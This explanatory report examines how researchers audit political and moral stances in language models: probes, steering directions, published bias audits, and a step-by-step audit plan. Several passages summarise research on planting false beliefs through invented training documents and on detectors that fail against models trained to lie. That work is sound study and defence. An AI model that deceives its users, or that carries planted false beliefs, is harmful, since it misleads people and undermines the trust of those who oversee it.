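Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a belief-like state must last through a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how long a probe's readings last, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained the probe on simple questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and measured how far apart it placed the correct and incorrect answers. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's readings also reversed, so it had been tracking something closer to "the right thing to say here" than to truth.

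The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training, to find a direction that stayed the same whether or not the model was reversing its answers. They replayed a published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed, and the model's answers changed with them, while readings for general science questions hardly changed. The model's accuracy fell from 78 per cent to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions.

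A reversal like this has at least three possible explanations. The probe may have stopped tracking truth, the model may have changed its mind, or it may be playing a role. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play, largely because of a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking, which seems more like role-play than a change of mind. A science-fiction story on a similar theme, clearly presented as fiction, had a much weaker effect.

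But a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model may then be answering honestly when it contradicts its earlier statement, although a researcher would probably label the answer a lie. If a probe disagrees with that label, nobody can say which is wrong without an independent way to establish what the model believes.

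Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they took the readings after the model had been given an answer, so they can't say whether the state causes the answers. Even so, the result is evidence against training a probe once and using it everywhere. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in one with 4 billion, so reassuring results from small models may not hold for large ones. For Model C, the readings of a probe trained on questions with no stated asker might mean something different after the asker says he is a priest. Researchers would have to check the probe separately for each asker, using questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking.

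### Directions for left and right

Researchers have also looked for directions that correspond to political opinion rather than truth. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave eight open models pairs of statements, one from the left and one from the right, and took the difference in activity within each pair. They used the main pattern in these differences as the direction. Using separate directions for different political dimensions helped them avoid mixing up, for example, economic and social views. Pushing activity along a direction, or *steering*, made the models write responses with the chosen leaning.

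In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) examined the attention units of three open models and found directions along which similar American political perspectives lie close together. In related work, researchers train probes to predict DW-NOMINATE scores, which place members of the US Congress on a scale from liberal to conservative based on their votes.

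Those scores describe other people. A historian can rank a hundred senators from left to right without sharing the politics of any of them, and a model needs the same information about where each senator stands to write a convincing speech for each. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) interprets the political directions as part of a mapping from a context to the beliefs that a person in that context would plausibly hold. On that reading, a model with no politics of its own could still have a direction for ideology.

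Steering shows that the direction can affect what the model writes, but not whether the politics are the model's own. An instruction to write as a conservative can also change the writing, and neither method shows where the default assistant stands politically. A direction that changes a speech may not change the model's decisions. Zhang, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, therefore steered a model on several tasks, including detecting political bias and simulating voters' preferences, though the voter task again concerns other people's opinions.

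Steering a model can also change much more than the direction's label suggests. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, steered three small models along a direction that made them agree more strongly that they were conscious. This also changed their answers about religion. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average answer on life after death rose from −0.73 to 0.53, close to the human average of 0.61. The researchers conclude that safety training had suppressed a connected set of beliefs.

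Their other figures suggest that steering may partly have made the models give higher ratings to everything. On a scale from 0 to 10, it raised the amount of mind that the models attributed to technological objects from 1.9 to 6.8, almost as high as their rating for humans, which stayed at about 7. Steering did not reduce the models' scores on reasoning tests, so it had not simply impaired them, but a general tendency to agree would not reduce those scores either.

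To test whether a political direction carries the model's own view, researchers would have to compare that view with someone else's. They could ask the assistant what a named senator thinks of assisted dying and then what it would recommend itself, choosing senators on both sides of the issue. If the reading along the direction changes with the senator in both answers, it reflects whom the text is about. The evidence that the direction carries the model's own view would be much stronger if the reading stayed the same for the assistant's own recommendations, across wordings and askers, and if removing the direction changed those recommendations but not the descriptions of senators.

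### Beliefs that researchers have planted

An internal test is easier to evaluate when researchers know where a belief came from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They measured *belief depth* by testing whether the model used a planted fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembled its activity for things it really knew.

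One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model would apply this fact in other tasks by having it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether it would stick to the fact when challenged, by telling it that its training had included something false and by having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

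The researchers compared several ways of planting a false fact in a model, including describing it persuasively in the system prompt and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true. Both methods made the model use the fact in related tasks. With both, an ordinary truth probe usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false. When challenged, however, the prompted models often stopped asserting the fact, while the trained models mostly kept asserting it and sometimes argued that the challenger should accept it too.

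A probe can indicate that a model represents a claim as true even if a few minutes of argument would make the model drop it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to believe whatever facts its prompt supplies. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs still gave way to repeated push-back more easily than beliefs trained in directly.

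Training also had limits. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe, which searched for any direction that could separate planted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a planted fact, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

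Measuring belief depth suits this problem better than using a probe alone, because it tests whether answers, reasoning and internal activity agree. But all the planted beliefs were factual, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test beliefs about how things ought to be.

A study from October 2026 comes closer to attitudes. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained a separate version of each model for each of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable, using reactions written from that belief. The reactions rarely named the belief. The researchers then gave the models new situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief, and recorded which reply the model assigned the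 highest probability.

Before training, the models' choices did not consistently reflect a single belief, and in six of the ten models the most common belief changed with the system prompt. After training, the models chose the trained belief in 31 to 41 per cent of cases on kinds of question absent from the training, up from 17 per cent. The training also affected unrelated behaviour. Models trained to believe they were incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to believe they were capable, on factual questions that both could answer.

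Wu and colleagues found part of the cause inside the network. They estimated a direction from a dozen questions of the kind used in training and added it to the activity of untrained models. At its strongest, this produced 30 to 60 per cent of the shift that training had caused on the other kinds of question. One internal change can therefore move many different answers together, as a belief should.

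It is less clear how far this is a belief about particular situations. When the researchers subtracted each reply's probability after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over similar ones. Much of the effect in that model may therefore be a preference for certain kinds of reply regardless of the situation. The researchers use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that behaves as the psychological theory predicts.

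Researchers can also use planted beliefs to test lie detectors, which compare what a model says with what it seems to believe. *Did you lie?* describes 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning suggested that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when researchers merely prompted the model to lie, but every detector that relied on internal activity or token probabilities did much worse when the model had been trained to lie. A mismatch between a probe and an answer is therefore weak evidence of a concealed view, particularly if post-training taught the model to give that answer.

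### Translating activity into text

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to find. Newer tools describe a network's activity in ordinary language, so they might reveal an influence that nobody had thought to test for. A description of Model C's activity just before it answers no, for example, might mention the asker's religion.

Such a description can be fluent and still wrong, so an auditor should treat it as a hypothesis. If it mentions the asker's religion, researchers can remove that information from the network's activity and check whether the answer changes from no to yes.

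## Writing up an audit of political or moral stance

Audits tend to end with a quotable sentence, such as "ChatGPT leans left". This can mean that users receive slanted text, that the default assistant tends to take one side, or that the model itself believes or values something. Even a careful audit of one of these claims can mislead if its headline states a different one.

| Claim | Example about assisted dying | Evidence it needs |
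|---|---|---|
| What users receive | Most patients who ask this chatbot read more arguments for legalisation than against it | Real conversations, or tests of the actual product with its instructions and memory, weighted by what people ask |
| How the default assistant tends to answer | The assistant usually favours legalisation when nobody has given it a role | A named version, new conversations, many wordings and askers, and freedom to take no side |
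| What the model believes or values | The model values patients' control over their own deaths | Everything in the row above, a stated account of belief or value, and success in predicting the model's advice and trade-offs in other tasks |

A slant in a model's answers can matter whether or not the model holds any beliefs, just as a slanted leaflet can change votes. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long extracts from a briefing in The Economist, describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington and others. Democrats who used a model with a Republican bias became much more likely to take Republican positions, especially if nobody had told them about the bias. Republicans who used a model with a Democratic bias moved the other way.

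### Audits of what users receive

Outside researchers rarely see real conversations. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, which discussed an earlier ChatGPT, argued that companies should publish transparency reports because a chatbot's effects depend on what people ask it, and outsiders have no data on that.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reports running an automatic grader, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, over a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. The grader checked for five faults: dismissing the user's political viewpoint, amplifying the slant of the question, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing a political question without good reason. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed signs of political bias.

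That figure measures the right thing, since it comes from what people actually asked. But it is a share of all responses, including recipes and code. If one response in 200 concerned politics, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 2 per cent of the political ones. The estimate also depends on how many biased replies the grader misses. If it caught only one in five, the true rate could be five times as high. A reader therefore needs to know the rate among political conversations and how often the grader catches replies that people have already judged to be biased.

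Outsiders usually reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it text. CITP, citing Kirgis and colleagues (2026), warns that commercial products differ substantially from the models behind these interfaces. A product adds the company's instructions, tools for finding information, and often a memory of the user. An API test can show how a model answers under the tester's conditions, but a claim about ChatGPT's users requires a test of ChatGPT. For this reason, CITP ran its own audit through 160 people's accounts. But political scientists chose the questions, so the audit measured what those users would have read if they had asked those questions.

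Whether a text is slanted also depends partly on who reads it. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments of their slant. Readers, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, readers saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model's answers to 18 of the questions. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, readers found the answers more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

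The claim is about perceived slant, and the design supports it well. The researchers told Fox Business that they were assessing how users perceive the models' default slant, not the companies' motives. The large number of judgments makes the estimate for each topic precise, but the study covers only 30 topics, and a different 30 could give a different total. Readers judged answers that the researchers had requested, so the study doesn't show how often users get answers like them.

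### Audits of the default assistant

OpenAI's main test used about 500 prompts instead of real traffic. It covered 100 topics, each with five questions that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader scored each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower, a drop of about 0.03 to 0.04. The answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above 0, so part of each score may reflect strict grading. OpenAI doesn't say how many times it repeated each prompt, so it is hard to tell how much a score would change on a second run.

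Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* objects that adding bias to a question changes the question. The liberal version of one question is why the country funds a "racist" militarised border while children die, and the conservative version is why the army doesn't guard the border against an invasion. Good answers to these would contain different facts. This has little effect on each reply's own score, because the grader checks every reply for the same five faults. It matters more for OpenAI's finding that charged liberal prompts pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did, because the liberal prompts may have been more provocative.

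Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's replies to 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as a persuasive essay, an analysis or a joke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
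|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | The company's own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | The company's own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | The company's own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | The company's own |

Anthropic had recently added instructions about political even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, and says that system prompts can appreciably change the results. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is therefore a gap between two configurations. (Gemini did best without any system prompt, so a model doesn't need one to score well.)

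A high even-handedness score means that a model treats opposing requests alike. It doesn't mean that each reply is balanced. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46 per cent of its replies, so a user who asked for an essay arguing one side often got only that side. The score also doesn't show whether the model has a political lean. A model could write equally strong essays for both parties and still recommend the same party's bill whenever someone asked it to choose. Anthropic has also trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Anthropic claims only even-handedness, and says that very different measures of bias might give different results.

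The Washington Post's test, by contrast, made models prioritise their arguments by limiting each answer to 30 words. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall to six models through their APIs, with a system prompt that set the word limit and a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80 per cent for GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Gab's Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

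Claude and Grok differ by a single answer out of 30. If the 30 questions were a random sample of political questions, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 would run from about 63 to 90 per cent. The Post also asked every question five times and found the balance of arguments fairly stable, so random variation between repeats doesn't explain the result. But it used only one wording per question, and repeating that wording five times would not have exposed Model B.

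OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, could replicate them because the Post had published its prompt. The article then removed parts of the prompt, and finally some of the questions.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
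| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

The word limit clearly matters, since 30 words leave little room for a second side. The prompt also told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The writer suspects that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side, though the results of testing this were within the margin of error.

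For the last row, the writer made a different kind of change, keeping a question only if at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The removed questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, had supplied about 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 one-sided answers. Removing them is reasonable in a test of partisan bias, because most Republicans would also reject conquest. But GPT-5.5's answers stayed the same, so the fall from 34 to 16 per cent comes from a change in what counts as a political question.

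The lean remained even when the answers were less one-sided. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave arguments from both sides 81 per cent of the time, but under stricter scoring 73 per cent of its answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with about 30 per cent of Claude's. An accurate headline for the Post's test would have been that most of the models often gave only left-leaning arguments when limited to 30 words. That result is useful evidence that the default assistant leans left, but it is a poor guide to how one-sided an ordinary ChatGPT answer is.

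All these tests leave out the asker, whose stated party was enough to reverse many of the answers that Törnberg and Schimmel collected.

### Audits that claim to find values

In June 2026 The Economist tried to find out what worldviews models contain by giving 25 of them questions from the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's morals and beliefs in more than 100 countries since 1981. It used the answers to place each model on two axes, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on economic security to an emphasis on personal freedom. Most models' answers were more secular and put more emphasis on personal freedom than even those of the Western democracies. Grok's answers also emphasized personal freedom but were closer to the traditional end than those of nearly any country. On a second set of questions, from a survey of American voters, all the models were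 closer to Biden's voters than to Trump's.

A model's distance from the countries on this map is easy to misread. Each country's point is an average of many people who disagree, so a model can lie beyond every national average and still answer much as millions of individuals would. The axes also come from patterns in human answers that may not hold for models. For example, people who give secular answers to some questions tend to give them to others. Sakhawat and colleagues found almost no connection between models' scores on the Political Compass and their scores on another test of the same trait.

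Replies that take no side are hard to place on a map of political positions. When asked whether schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Claude set out the arguments and declined to take a side. An auditor who scores this reply as a midpoint answer attributes a moderate opinion to Claude that it never expressed.

The findings should also name a version and a language. Tunguz (2026), in *AI Worldviews*, points out that DeepSeek R1 lay close to OpenAI's GPT-4o but at the opposite end of the traditional–secular axis from DeepSeek V4 Flash. A statement about "DeepSeek's values" would therefore be wrong about at least one of the two DeepSeek models. On language, Why Evolution Is True quotes The Economist's account of a study by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less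 free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured the regime, compared with answers in English.

A map of answers can't show why the models lean left. *Why Evolution Is True* concludes that they do because academics with liberal views train them, which may be part of the explanation. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* suggests other possible causes, including that models defer to expert bodies and that companies build them for an international public.

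The Center for AI Safety makes the boldest claim, describing the rankings in its *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* as each model's "own" preferences and values. The dashboard ranks people, companies and countries by how much each model favours them, based on thousands of forced choices between two options. These choices don't show whether the preferences would persist if the model could answer "no preference", and GPT-4o's ranking of countries did not. They also don't show whether the preferences affect tasks such as advising an investor or summarising a trade dispute.

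### Moral audits

Political audits can compare a model with two parties, but a moral question may have no such reference points, and people who have thought hard about it may still disagree. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas et al., 2026) suggests a different target, moral competence, which is giving morally appropriate answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. It distinguishes this from moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, whatever their basis. A model that had memorised a hospital's past decisions could perform well on familiar cases without any moral competence.

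A researcher can test for competence by changing one detail of a case at a time. Suppose a model advises on requests for assisted dying. The researcher could give it 100 pairs of cases in which only a relevant detail differs, such as whether the patient has asked once or repeatedly, and another 100 in which only an irrelevant detail differs, such as the patient's surname.

| Model's behaviour | Advice changes with the relevant detail | Advice changes with the irrelevant detail |
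|---|---|---|
| Approves every request | 0 in 100 | 0 in 100 |
| Approves 70% at random | 42 in 100 | 42 in 100 |
| Responds to the patient's wishes | 60 in 100 | 4 in 100 |

An auditor who measured only consistency would rank the first model highest. The gap between the two columns is a better sign of competence, as long as the relevant detail moves the advice in a sensible direction. With this design, the auditor doesn't have to decide which requests a hospital should approve, but still needs agreement on which details are relevant. Some details will be contested. For example, religious and secular readers may disagree about whether a patient's faith should affect the advice, so the auditor should have a varied group of people classify the details before testing begins.

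Auditors can then describe what the model responds to, for example "its advice depended strongly on how often the patient had asked, and hardly at all on the patient's name". This is more informative than calling the model "pro-choice" or "consequentialist", and the data can support it.

### The American neutrality requirement

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first is truthfulness on factual questions. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. The order required agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

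*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (Axios, October 2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply with the order. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies, and for a way for users to report outputs that break the order's principles. A supplier has to test against the terms of its own contract, which may be more specific than the order or newer than the guidance.

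The order places one requirement on outputs and another on developers' conduct, and only the first can be tested directly. An agency that uses a model to summarise public comments on a proposed rule could submit the same comments twice, swapping which party's supporters appear to have written them, and check whether the summaries treat them differently. It could also run paired requests like Anthropic's. Either test should use the agency's own system prompt and tools.

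No set of answers can show that a developer intentionally encoded a judgment. The Decoder notes that Grok leaned left on many of the Post's questions but took a solely right-leaning position on trans rights, matching Elon Musk's public stance, and infers that someone probably intervened. That suspicion is reasonable, but confirming it would take system prompts, instructions to the people who rate answers, and training records. A model could fail a test of outputs because of a lean nobody intended, such as one from the mix of text in pretraining, without its developer breaking the rule on conduct.

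A test also needs a standard of neutrality, and the order's two principles can conflict. If most economists think a tariff raises prices, a reply that gives equal space to the opposite view is balanced but less accurate. One solution is to classify the questions in advance, requiring accuracy on factual questions and equal treatment on questions of values. A score at the centre of a political questionnaire would not establish neutrality. Debevc and colleagues observe that nothing guarantees the centre of the Political Compass matches the average view of any real public.

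On some accounts of belief, a model could pass every such test and still have political beliefs, as a civil servant can. The requirement does not depend on whether the model has any.

### Planning the audit

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether a chatbot's default assistant takes a side on assisted dying. The procedure below would also work for most political questions.

1. Write the finding before collecting any answers, with blanks for the numbers. For example: "In new English conversations in March, version X favoured legalisation in __ per cent of replies, opposed it in __ per cent and took no side in __ per cent." This fixes the claim, and makes it harder to drift later from "replies favoured" to "the model believes". If the group cares about what its own patients will read, the sentence has to name the hospital's product, and the test has to use it.

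2. Define which wordings and askers the finding covers. Real questions from patients are the best source of wordings, and several readers should check that they all ask the same thing. The askers should include people whose preferred answer is hard to guess, as well as some with a known position. If the finding is about patients, the mix of wordings and askers should match theirs.

3. Spread the sample widely, then repeat. Fifty wordings with each of ten askers make 500 combinations, and asking each one twice in separate conversations takes 1,000 calls. The repeats show how much of the variation is random, and sorting the answers by wording and then by asker shows where the rest comes from.

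4. Let the model answer in its own words first, and count replies that take no side as a separate result. The finding should give support as a share of all replies, not only of those that took a side. A forced yes-or-no version can follow as a separate test with its own line in the results. The auditor should also separate refusals from replies that set out both sides, because a patient learns something from the second.

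5. Check the scoring against people. Two readers who don't know which model or asker produced a reply should label a few hundred at random, and a grader from a different company should label them too. High agreement between models isn't enough. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs and human raters on only 85 per cent in a similar exercise, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake. The disagreements are worth reading one by one. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed although one reply sounded helpful and never did what the user had asked.

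6. Fill in the blanks, and add an error bar that treats wordings, not single answers, as the independent units. Name the model version, the dates, the language, the system prompt and whether the test used an API or the product. Publish the prompts and replies, so that a company which says it can't reproduce the result has something definite to dispute.

An auditor with a smaller budget should reduce the number of repeats per wording before reducing the number of wordings. A claim about belief or value requires more than these six steps, and the sentence in step 1 must also predict how the model will behave on other tasks, such as advising an ethics committee.

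### Findings for Models A, B and C

The findings below use the original test of 100 forced answers per model. They assume that Model B's three odd wordings all contain the word "killing", and that Model C's three odd askers are the priest, the campaigner and the conservative voter.

| Model | A finding the answers support | An overstated version |
|---|---|---|
| A | "When it had to answer yes or no, Model A said assisted dying should be legal in 70 of 100 new conversations. The proportion was the same for all ten versions, and answers to the same version often conflicted. We found a tendency to say yes, but no settled position." | "Model A is 70 per cent sure that assisted dying should be legal." |
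| B | "Model B always said yes to seven wordings and always said no to the three that used the word 'killing'. Its answer depended on how we described the practice. The total of 70 per cent reflects how many wordings of each kind we wrote." | "Model B is undecided about assisted dying." |
| C | "Model C always said yes to seven askers and always said no to a priest, a campaigner against assisted dying and a conservative voter. We did not test whether it would give them a flat no in its own words. The total reflects our choice of askers." | "Model C supports assisted dying but lies to religious and conservative users." |

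The overstated sentence about Model A treats how often the model gives an answer as how strongly it believes that answer. The supported finding is the only one of the three in which the total helps much in predicting what the next user will hear, because neither the wording of the question nor who asked it changed the odds.

"Undecided" is wrong for Model B because it gave the same answer every time it saw a given wording. The auditor could also say that Model B distinguishes helping a patient to die from killing, but should first test new wordings of both kinds. There are only three examples, and they may share something else, such as being shorter than the rest.

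The sentence about Model C makes two claims that the answers can't support. "Lies" requires evidence that the model believes something other than what it says, and "supports" requires answers to people whose own opinion is hard to guess. A claim about what users will hear is easier to make. If people like the three odd askers are 5 per cent of the hospital's patients, and the rest are like the other seven, about 95 per cent of patients who ask for a yes or no will hear yes. The hospital can act on that figure, and on the possibility that its religious patients will hear the opposite, without deciding what Model C believes.
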